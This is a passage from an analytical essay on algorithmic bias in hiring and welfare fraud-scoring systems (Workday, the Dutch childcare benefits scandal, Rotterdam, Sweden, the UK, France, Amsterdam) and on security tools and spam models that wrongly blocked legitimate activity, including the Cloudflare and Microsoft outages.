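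To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. They have evidence of a disparity by race and sex, and have named the features they blame. They have not publicly shown how often employers followed the grades, or whether the same people would have got interviews without the grades. Even if they prove all three elements, Workday could argue that the criteria were relevant to the jobs. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Her rulings will determine who can sue together, but will not settle whether the software discriminates.

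### Federal enforcement since 2025

The case has become more important because the federal government has largely stopped bringing others like it. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. By the end of September, the EEOC had moved to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in federally funded programmes.

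An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991. Private plaintiffs like Mobley can still rely on it, and states can still apply it under their own laws. Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest less than three months after the order. Federal agencies also still pursue disparate treatment, as the job advertisements case shows, so a programmed age limit like the one alleged at iTutorGroup would remain an obvious target. The federal retreat from disparate impact most affects cases about learned models and statistical scores, because these systems rarely contain an explicit rule about a protected trait.

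The EEOC's earlier work still helps the plaintiffs. The agency filed a brief in Mobley's case in 2024, and in March 2026 Lin found persuasive its longstanding view that the ADEA covers job applicants. But private plaintiffs can't demand records before suing, as the agency can. They depend on what a judge orders the other side to hand over. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* describes a ruling that limited access to Workday's bias tests and applicant data but required the company to produce demographic reports prepared for the government.

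## Official and press investigations of welfare algorithms

Investigators of European welfare systems have often obtained more evidence than the people suing Workday, who, according to the company, still have no figures on applicants' ages after more than three years. Regulators can enter offices and demand documents, parliamentary committees can question ministers, and reporters can use freedom-of-information laws to request a public body's code. They have most closely examined the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay years of support. The algorithm that people often call racist and blame for the scandal did discriminate, but it had selected only a small minority of the parents whom the state now recognises as victims.

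### How the Dutch model scored applications

About 583,000 Dutch households receive an allowance towards childcare costs. The state pays it in advance, usually before checking the details, and reclaims any excess later. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office, then a branch of the tax service, ran a risk model every month before the payments went out. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the model in its July 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

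The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. The model added up the points for each application and converted the total to a score between 0 and 1. One employee said the 100 highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers, but the office said it checked nearly everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. The employee's figure can't be right for the whole period, because the model picked about 26,000 childcare applications in 80 months, or roughly 325 a month.

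A caseworker then decided whether the family got the money, but could not see which indicators had raised the score.

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Dutch citizens who also had a second nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not use the country of origin of non-Dutch applicants. The office's director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score but was never enough to make it high. The office said it used the indicator from 2013, but its records of the model's training only go back to March 2016. It dropped the indicator in October 2018, saying that nationality no longer helped to predict errors.

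The authority found this use of nationality discriminatory. Foreigners can claim the allowance if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, so the office had good reason to check residence status, but the model had no indicator for it. The model therefore scored foreign parents as equally risky on this point, whether or not they were entitled to the allowance.

Another indicator, the "age" of an applicant's citizen number, had a similar effect. It probably worked as a proxy for migration, because adults who have recently moved to the Netherlands have new numbers. The Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) drew attention to this indicator in a 2022 letter to parliament, having not explicitly discussed it in earlier letters. The ministry's analysis found that the people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

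### From a flag to a debt

The benefits office later studied what happened to the people its model had picked for manual review, in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Families making a new application got nothing until the review was over, while families that had reported a change kept receiving their old payment. Caseworkers usually wrote to ask for evidence. If the reply was missing or incomplete, the law required the office to send a reminder and wait until its deadline had passed before stopping the allowance. Most people in the study who should have had a reminder never got one. For a time, the office also used a letter that reminded people and stopped their allowance at the same time.

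Caseworkers cut or stopped the allowance in 60 to 70% of the cases the model selected. This figure may overstate how often the model found real mistakes. About half of the childcare applicants in the study's sample who received a letter did not answer it fully, so some of the "incorrect" applications may only have lacked paperwork. If the office used those cases for training, the model would have learned partly to select people who don't answer official letters.

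The tax office interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance. For example, a family that had received €10,000 but could not account for €500 of its own contribution could have to repay the full €10,000, long after spending it on childcare.

Officials could label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could rule out a personal payment plan and make the debt harder to repay. They gave this label in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases the model had selected (12%), but in under 1% of the housing benefit cases. During some periods, they gave it to any parent whose debt exceeded a certain amount, without requiring evidence of what the parent had intended.

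On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to three children whose mother had such debts. The news blog De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the tax office reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight benefit years, though some of this was justified. In 2017 it seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month from a gross salary of about €3,718. She said she had lost her home twice, which the state did not dispute. She had already received €197,092 in compensation. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling in parliament the following week (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). The court treated the family as exceptional, so other children will not automatically get more money.

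None of these accounts reports that the model flagged this mother. Three of the eight benefit years had ended before the office first used the model.

### The model's share of the blame

The benefits office's study tried to isolate the effect of the model. Its staff read the files on 1,200 applications that the model had selected and 1,200 that the office had picked in other ways, and two professors oversaw the work. For childcare, the comparison group was people picked under the rule of thumb that a large allowance meant a large risk.

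| Childcare applications in the sample | Picked by the model | Picked for a large allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder sent after a missing or incomplete reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Marked for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Entered in a register of fraud signals within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
| Objection or review request at least partly successful | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |
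| Later recognised as a victim of the scandal | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The sample was designed to include different outcomes in equal numbers, so these rates don't apply to all applicants, but the columns can still be compared. The last row shows that parents picked by the model were no more likely to become recognised victims than parents picked for the size of their allowance. The danger seems to have come from being checked at all, and the method of selection made little difference.

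This does not show that the model was fair. The study tested whether caseworkers treated flagged people more harshly, and deliberately did not examine whether the model had been right to flag them. An office that is equally harsh to everyone it checks still discriminates if it checks foreigners more often. The office was also investigating itself, although it published unflattering figures, such as the number of missing reminders.

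The totals also suggest that the model played a limited role. It selected more than 80,000 people for checks on childcare or housing benefit, and about 5,500 of them had been recognised as victims by January 2024. That is roughly one in eight of the 43,000 parents recognised by 2026. Even for those 5,500, the problems may have started with something other than the model.

Amnesty International drew attention to the model in its report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Its press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), said that racial profiling was built into the design and that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud "as a result". The office's later figures do not support the second claim. Amnesty was more careful in its Q&A, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), which called the model a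 small but important part of the scandal.

Officials also discriminated without using the model. A team set up in 2013 looked for organised fraud at childcare agencies, after a criminal gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that staff had counted applications by nationality and searched records for nationality, and judged this discriminatory too.

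In December 2020, a parliamentary committee found that the tax office, the legislature and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. A second inquiry reported in February 2024. According to the benefits office's summary, it found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators, that nobody had corrected it for bias, and that the office had unlawfully passed risk scores on to others. The inquiry also criticised officials for confusing the risk of error with the risk of fraud. The office had designed the model to find applications likely to contain errors, which parents can make without committing fraud, for example by misjudging next year's childcare hours.

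### Victims and compensation

About 69,000 people had applied by the time applications closed at the end of 2023, and the state has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. They get back whatever the office wrongly reclaimed and receive at least €30,000 each, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a Dutch government notice. The average after a full assessment is over €40,000, which implies a total of at least €1.7 billion.

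Parents who lost more than this, such as a house or a job, can claim further damages. By March 2026, about 19,000 had done so and 3,300 had been paid, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government wants to make every remaining claimant an offer by the end of 2027. In September, the foundation handling many of the claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

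The number of victims is in doubt. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. These parents will not have to return the money. If the sources are right, almost half of the official total of 43,000 is wrong, and senior officials ignored internal warnings while genuine victims waited longer. On the other hand, about 7,400 parents were contesting their assessments in February. The official total is therefore the number of people the state agreed to compensate, which is not a reliable count of those it harmed.

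### Rotterdam and Sweden

How much outsiders can learn about a scoring system depends on which parts of it they get. The code usually shows which characteristics the system uses. With the trained model, they can also compare the scores of two invented people who differ in one respect. To estimate how often the system is wrong, they need records of real people and of what the agency found when it checked those people.

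After two years of trying, journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the code, model and training data for the system Rotterdam had used to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and decide whom to investigate. A score led only to an investigation, and there were hundreds of these a year according to Lighthouse, though *The Markup* wrote that the city used the system to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. The model took account of people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. Working with *WIRED*, Lighthouse rebuilt it and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

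Rotterdam's model also seems to have been bad at predicting fraud. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell called it essentially "random guessing" in a part of the series that Lighthouse Reports (2023) summarises. This undermines the usual defence of such systems, that catching fraud requires accepting some unfairness. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had already paused the system in 2021, after outside auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

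Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning on a much larger scale and, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024), largely in secret. Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the system was more likely to wrongly select people from vulnerable groups for investigation. According to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024), it disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners. Some parents went without money for basic needs while investigators looked into their claims.

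As with COMPAS, different base rates could explain part of this gap. The journalists had advice on this problem from Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the academics who reviewed their work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. The official in charge of the algorithm denied wrongdoing. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Sweden's data protection authority opened an inquiry in June 2025 and that the agency has since stopped using the model.

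### Britain and France

The British and French agencies still score claimants. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud among people who ask for an advance on their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, or about £570 each. People ask for an advance because they can't pay their bills until the first payment arrives, so even a short delay in paying it can hurt them.

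An internal DWP analysis obtained by the charity Public Law Project found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department said it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Both statements could be true, because the model scores close to a million claims a year and, as with the Workday figures, even a small gap can be statistically significant when the numbers are that large.

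The Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) best argument is that a caseworker reviews every claim the model flags. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the National Audit Office confirmed this. The review protects people from an automatic refusal, but they still have to wait. The Dutch tax office also had a caseworker review every flagged application, but this didn't help families whose caseworkers applied a harsh law.

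DWP plans to retrain the model to reduce the gaps for age and nationality. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that Amnesty told a parliamentary committee DWP cannot do the same for race or gender, because its data systems don't allow it to test for them. Amnesty's complaint that the department may have made its systems "untestable for discrimination" is hard to answer, because nationality or age can act as a proxy for ethnicity even when ethnicity is left out of the data, and nobody can then measure the effect. In August 2026, the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, said it had asked DWP for assurances about bias in the model after reports that some groups were more likely to have their benefit suspended (IMA, 2026).

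France's family benefits agency, the Cnaf, pays 13.8 million households a month and scores them for the risk of overpayment. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained versions of the source code in 2023. The system treated disabled people, single parents (mostly women) and the poor with suspicion from the outset, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). These groups may well have more overpayments, because a benefit that depends on income and family circumstances needs correcting whenever either changes. That would explain the high scores, but it wouldn't justify extra suspicion of people who have reported everything correctly.

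The Cnaf told Lighthouse that it had never audited the model for bias. Its ethics committee then discussed discriminatory bias in a new version in November 2025, and the agency introduced that version in January 2026. The Cnaf has also published the code and says that the checks also find people who are owed money. It had a strong incentive to change, because in October 2024 fifteen organisations had asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the scoring. A year later, the French ombudsperson sent the court an opinion that confirmed serious discrimination, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The coalition grew to 25 organisations in January 2026.

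In February, the claimants argued that the scoring was disproportionate and that it discriminated both directly and indirectly, which are roughly the European counterparts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. ENAR, an anti-racism network in the coalition, expected a hearing in spring 2026. The claimants want the judges to refer the case to the EU's top court, whose ruling would also matter for agencies outside France.

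### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

All these agencies either tested for bias late or did not let outsiders see the results. Amsterdam set out in 2021 to do better. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications that needed a closer look. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the aim was not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city listed the model in a public register of algorithms. The model used only 15 data points, an employee checked its selections, and the city analysed it for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. The city also said in advance that it would decide after a pilot whether the model was better for residents.

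Early tests showed bias, so the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the old files contain 1,000 foreign applicants, 400 of whom needed investigation, and 1,000 Dutch applicants, 200 of whom did. A common method gives each foreign case that needed investigation a weight of 0.75 and each such Dutch case a weight of 1.5, then adjusts the remaining cases so that each group still adds up to 1,000. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 30%, and the model no longer learns to treat signs of foreign nationality as signs of risk.

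However, reweighting makes the 200 Dutch cases count for 300, so any trait that happened to be common among them looks more suspicious than before. The correction can overshoot if new applicants differ from the people in the old files.

When Amsterdam tried the revised version of its welfare model, Smart Check, on real applications, the city still found bias, including against women. *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post from The Digital Speaker, says that the model was at first unfair to migrants and men, and later to Dutch nationals and women. The city concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective, according to the Pulitzer Center, and abandoned it.

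The safeguards arguably worked. The city looked for bias, found it in a limited pilot and stopped before scoring everyone, whereas Rotterdam had used its model on thousands of people without testing it. The pilot processed real applications, so the safeguards did not protect everyone, but it exposed far fewer people to that bias than a full launch would have.

The other reading is that Amsterdam had good intentions, expert advice and plenty of time and still could not build a fair model, so a less careful agency has little chance. This is a reasonable warning to governments that expect a bias check to solve the problem, and it fits the mathematical limits on satisfying several kinds of fairness at once. But one failed pilot can't show that every such model must fail, and scrapping this one only returned the decision to caseworkers, who may also be biased.

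I think the first reading is more convincing as a judgement of the city and the second as a prediction about the technology. The failure to make the model effective deserves as much attention as the bias. A city might reasonably accept a small, known disparity in return for many fewer needless investigations, but Smart Check gave it no such benefit.

### What agencies kept from investigators

Amsterdam released several versions of its model, along with data on how it had evaluated real applicants. This let reporters follow the bias from one version to the next. No settlement in the American cases made that possible. Other investigators had to work with whatever they could get. Rotterdam officials accidentally sent reporters key information, as Feathers (2023) recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. The DWP went to court to try to keep details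 of its model's data risks secret, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

Investigators with legal powers can still be given false or incomplete information. In July 2017, the Dutch tax service told the data protection authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The director of the benefits office admitted in April 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax service had misled his investigators several times.

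The authority visited the office and demanded documents, and eventually obtained eight scorecards, the oldest from March 2016. The office had not documented the model's earlier training, and the ministry concluded in 2022 that it could no longer reconstruct how the model had made its selections. Parents flagged in the model's first three years will probably never learn whether their nationality was the deciding factor.

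## Vendors' reports of security tools that blocked legitimate activity

The Dutch benefits office could not reconstruct how its model had selected families, but security companies keep detailed logs, and some publish an explanation within hours of a failure. These reports are good evidence of what broke, though they are much weaker evidence of how many people a fault blocked or what harm it caused them.

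### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's bot filter includes a machine-learning model that evaluates each request using about 60 traits, called features. The model needs a file that lists these features. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes so that the filter can react to new kinds of bots, and Cloudflare then sends it to every machine on its network.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables. The query looked up a table's columns without specifying which database it meant. Before the change it had found each column once. Now it also found the copies in the underlying tables, so it filled the file with duplicates. Cloudflare's software sets aside memory for at most 200 features, and the new file exceeded that limit. (The company also wrote that the file had doubled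 in size. Twice 60 is only 120, so the figures don't quite fit together.)

The effect on a website depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes visitors' requests to the site, handled its traffic. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Zero is lower than the score of an almost certain bot, so sites that blocked low scores blocked every visitor. Sites on this version that did not use the score in their rules were unaffected.

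The zeros appeared because the model never received a usable list of features and so failed to produce scores for the visitors. Its training was not at fault, so retraining would not have helped. Engineers restored an earlier version of the file and restarted the proxy.

They needed about three hours to get that far, partly because the fault looked like an attack. The permission change was reaching the database's machines gradually, so the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The status page, which runs outside Cloudflare's network, also went down by coincidence. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06.

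Most customers who were not already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel could not log in, because Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, failed to load on the login page. A shop owner who realised that a bot rule was blocking every shopper may have had no way to switch it off until about 13:10.

ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, recorded errors at sites behind Cloudflare from about 11:30, so there is independent evidence of the crash. The wrongful blocks are harder to confirm because an outside observer cannot easily tell whether the filter rejected a person or a bot.

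### Wrong verdicts in shared lists

Many security tools check a *reputation feed* instead of examining every file or web address themselves. The feed is a constantly updated list of verdicts, often supplied by another company. It identifies a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents.

SentinelOne sells software that protects companies' computers. According to its *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026), an outside feed classified a harmless file as malicious on 2 February 2026. Customers in several parts of the world got false alerts. Where customers had switched on automatic enforcement, the software also quarantined computers from the network.

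The wrong verdict came from the feed's supplier and SentinelOne passed it on, but the harm depended on whether customers had set the software to respond autonomously. Those who had could find a computer cut off from the network, while others only had an alert to dismiss.

A month later, Palo Alto Networks, a network security vendor, had a similar problem. Its service for looking up web addresses classified an address that helps deliver Microsoft Office content as phishing. Palo Alto Networks' *ADNS/ADNSR* (2026) attributes the error to several outside feeds that all rated the address malicious. Agreement between feeds is weak evidence if they copy from each other or rely on the same original report.

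### Signatures that matched harmless software

A *signature* is a pattern that identifies a known attack. It works as a fixed rule, and a badly written one can match far more than its author intended. When a device joins a network, it usually announces a name for itself. Some attacks on D-Link routers hide a command in that name, and in May 2026 Palo Alto Networks distributed a signature to block them. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Content 9104 Pulled Out* (2026), the signature searched for the text of a command without checking whether the text stood alone. A rule that looked for the real command "cat" in this way would also block a laptop called "catherine". (The company did not publish the actual text.)

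A signature can also start matching legitimate software without anyone changing it. On 13 June 2025, Bitdefender's signature for Poweliks, a family of malware, matched a new script that Microsoft had released for use during a Windows update, and Bitdefender's software blocked the script on some computers. Thorough testing before the signature's release would not have caught this, because the script did not exist yet. To catch such errors, a vendor would have to retest its old signatures whenever Microsoft releases new software. In *False positive detection for powershell scripts* (2025), Bitdefender promises better tests of this kind.

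In October 2025, Trend Micro corrected its behaviour monitoring after the feature blocked two programs connected with Windows Update (Trend Micro, 2025). This mistake is easy to make because installers and malware both change parts of the operating system that ordinary programs leave alone. A security tool that blocks updates can also leave known vulnerabilities unpatched.

### Links and accounts at Microsoft

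For about seven and a half hours on 2 September 2026, many Microsoft customers could not open links to Google searches because Safe Links, which checks links in emails and Teams messages, had classified them as malicious. TechSpot (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed "inaccurate" behaviour in its threat detection and began a review of how it classifies web addresses. That explanation leaves unclear whether the cause was a bad list, a bad rule or a learned model.

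In April 2025, Entra, the service that controls sign-ins to Microsoft's business products, locked users out of safe accounts. It had been logging some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, when it should have logged only information about the tokens. Microsoft discovered this on 18 April and cancelled the tokens as a precaution. The cancellation, rather than a detector's judgement, accidentally generated alerts that those users' credentials might have leaked, which led Entra to block the accounts. Microsoft said it had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

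Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) is an account by a user who had to reset a password to get back in. The user's log recorded the event at 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April. Microsoft told customers that the alerts occurred early on Sunday 20 April, and the user saw nothing about the problem on Microsoft's health dashboard. A customer who relied on either source could have spent the weekend investigating a break-in that had not happened.

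### Learned models in Microsoft's spam filter

The best confirmed cases of a learned model misjudging legitimate activity come from Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. In April 2025, it marked legitimate emails from Adobe as spam for two days. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that Microsoft blamed a machine-learning model, which apparently misclassified the emails because they resembled spam. Emails with links to Adobe's website were affected most.

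Less than two days after that fix, the service began to quarantine messages from Gmail. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's notices, dates the start to 26 April and lists the problem as still open on 1 May. Microsoft eventually went back to the previous version of its model. The company said its monitoring confirmed that this had solved the problem, according to a statement reproduced on the technology site DigitPatrox. The errors stopped when Microsoft changed the model back, which is better evidence of the cause than an engineer's first guess.

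Other faults in the same service look identical to someone waiting for an email. In August 2024, Exchange Online quarantined messages that contained images, which Spam Resource's *Microsoft 365 was quarantining some image-containing emails (EX873252)* (2024) attributes to a false match with a malware signature. From 5 February 2026, the service quarantined legitimate emails because it had marked their links as phishing, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026). Microsoft's explanation does not confirm that a learned model was at fault.

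The learned models in these cases misjudged emails, and a list triggered the SentinelOne quarantines, so no learned model's mistake cut a computer off from its network.

| Case | Duration | Reported reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne, February 2026 | Nearly 4 hours from first notice to all-clear | Systems in five countries | Corrected the feed and allowed the file everywhere |
| Palo Alto Networks, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | No figure | Disabled the faulty detection |
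| Palo Alto Networks, May 2026 | Corrected by the next day | "Multiple customers" | Released a narrower signature |
| Bitdefender, June 2025 | 3 hours 23 minutes from first warning to fix | "Some endpoints" | Released a corrected signature |
| Google links, September 2026 | About 7.5 hours | Not disclosed | Corrected the classification |
| Entra, April 2025 | 5 hours of alerts, by Microsoft's account | "A small percentage of users" had tokens in the log | Users could reset their passwords |
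| Emails with images, August 2024 | About 4 hours | Not disclosed | Released the emails |
| Adobe emails, April 2025 | 50 hours | Not disclosed | Adjusted the learned model |
| Gmail messages, April 2025 | At least 5 days | Not disclosed | Restored the previous model |

The two cases involving learned models lasted longest in this table. With so few cases, that could be chance, but it may also be because a learned model has no single entry for "Gmail" that an engineer could correct. Spam filter errors probably also take longer to notice, since nobody gets an error message about an email that never arrives.

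### Why one mistake reaches everyone at once

A wrong entry in a shared feed reaches every customer who relies on it, and automatic enforcement acts on it before anyone has checked it. InfoQ (2026) reports that faulty settings spread almost instantly across hundreds of Cloudflare's data centres in November 2025 and again on 5 December. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) states that in the December incident, traffic failed for 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

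Vendors have good reason to send updates to all customers quickly, because attackers change their methods all the time and customers who get a new signature a day late are exposed for that day.

But this speed makes an average error rate misleading, because the usual base-rate calculation estimates how many false alarms to expect, not when they will come. Suppose a website has the same number of visitors every hour, and its bot filter works perfectly all year except for three hours in which it blocks everyone. Its false-positive rate for the year is only about 0.03%, but the errors would still do serious harm if those three hours fell on the day that concert tickets went on sale.

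An update can also do great damage without the security tool misjudging anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update containing faulty data that its validation software had missed. Fortune's *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024) reports that the data made Windows crash on about 8.5 million computers. The outage disrupted hospitals, banks and broadcasters. The software had not classified any of its customers' files or users as hostile, although people often cite the outage as a case of a security tool attacking its own customers. It resembles the crash of Cloudflare's newer proxy. The cause of that crash also produced false positives on the older proxy, which were a different kind of failure.

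### The outages of November 2026

People often blame AI or hackers for an outage before anyone has examined the fault. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide for almost a day. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States, and within a few more days JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had failures too. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that social media users blamed cyberattacks and rogue AI. Every affected organisation denied that hackers were responsible. The magazine cites The Wall Street Journal's finding that in most cases an upgrade had gone wrong.

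Microsoft has given the fullest explanation. Its *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*, a fix introduced the defect in July. It had no visible effect for over three months. Then, when about 14% of the servers were offline, Microsoft's system moved traffic from Teams onto the rest, and American office hours brought the usual peak in demand. Servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to others, and those failed as well. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the company ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.

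The FAA blamed a copper wire, a vendor, an overloaded network and a router in turn, as a critic complained in the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). On 1 December its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician in Arkansas had struggled to install a router because the fibre line had an undetected fault. The technician eventually forced the installation through, which flooded the network with messages, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the transport secretary has asked for an independent investigation. The details may therefore change again, but neither side blames AI, and the secretary has said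 that the FAA's own AI tool played no part.

Senator Mark Warner and the former White House official Anne Neuberger both suggested that AI caused the outages indirectly, by finding so many security flaws that organisations rushed out too many fixes at once. The theory has some support, since Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October update, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur. But Neuberger was speaking about the NSA and said only that she suspected it. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* quotes her remark from the Financial Times. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, states the theory as fact for the NSA and the banks. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance, and JPMorgan blamed a software bug.

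The theory fits the two best-documented outages poorly. Microsoft's defect dates from July, well before the big October update, and the FAA's trouble began when a technician installed new equipment. It could still explain some of the other outages, but the owners of those systems have published very little about them.

Some experts argued that so many failures in a week could not be a coincidence, but extra press attention may explain part of the cluster. After two major outages, reporters were looking for more, and an interruption on an internal NSA network would probably not have made the news otherwise.

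Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, made a better objection when he asked how a company that does not know the cause of an outage can already know that it was not an attack. A denial on the first day is weak evidence, but it deserves more weight once the company has published a sequence of events that outside engineers can check for consistency. Cloudflare's engineers made the opposite mistake in 2025, when they suspected an attack and there was none.

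### Remedies and their limits

After these failures, vendors most often promise a *staged rollout*, in which they send an update to a small share of machines and watch for trouble before continuing. CrowdStrike promised this in 2024, along with more control for customers over when updates arrive. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it now handles most configuration changes this way, including the file that failed in November, and that its system automatically reverses changes that cause trouble.

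A staged rollout catches only faults that appear during the rollout. Microsoft's July defect reached its servers over several weeks, and nobody saw a problem at any stage. By November, Microsoft could not quickly reverse such an old change with its normal tools. Engineers had to write a new update, apply it to groups of servers and restart them.

Cloudflare also changed how its software handles unreadable files. The software should now keep using the last good version, an approach the company calls "fail stale". If there is no earlier version, it should let traffic through without a bot check. In November 2025, this would have spared legitimate visitors but let in some bots. That makes sense for a news site, but a bank might reasonably prefer to be unavailable for an hour.

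These checks would not have stopped the bad verdict at SentinelOne. The file in the feed had a properly formatted hash and label, but the label was wrong. A vendor can watch for a sudden jump in the number of things its tool blocks, as Bitdefender did, but a real attack also causes one. Bitdefender's monitoring raised the alarm at 00:35 UTC, and staff identified the cause at 02:50.

For such errors, vendors keep an *allowlist*, a list of items the tool must not block. SentinelOne sent one to all its customers' machines within hours. An exception for a single hash is fairly safe because it covers only that exact file. Users under pressure sometimes exempt a whole folder instead, and malware can then hide there.

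Vendors also need an emergency switch that works during an outage. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage can lock out the people trying to repair it. The company promised more switches to turn off individual features across its whole network. It has since built backup access to 18 important services and, on 7 April 2026, held a drill with more than 200 staff.

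### Losses missing from the reports

Vendors usually treat a fault as over once they have fixed their side of it. After its first repairs, SentinelOne was still helping customers with what it called "cleanup". In February 2026, while trying to release quarantined emails, Microsoft found that the unblocking process was also faulty. Some messages were still stuck nearly a week after the problem began, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*.

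When a vendor gives a percentage without a total, readers can't tell how many messages were affected. After the fault with image emails in 2024, Microsoft said it had released more than 99% of the affected messages, according to SC Magazine. If there were a million of them, up to 10,000 might still have been blocked.

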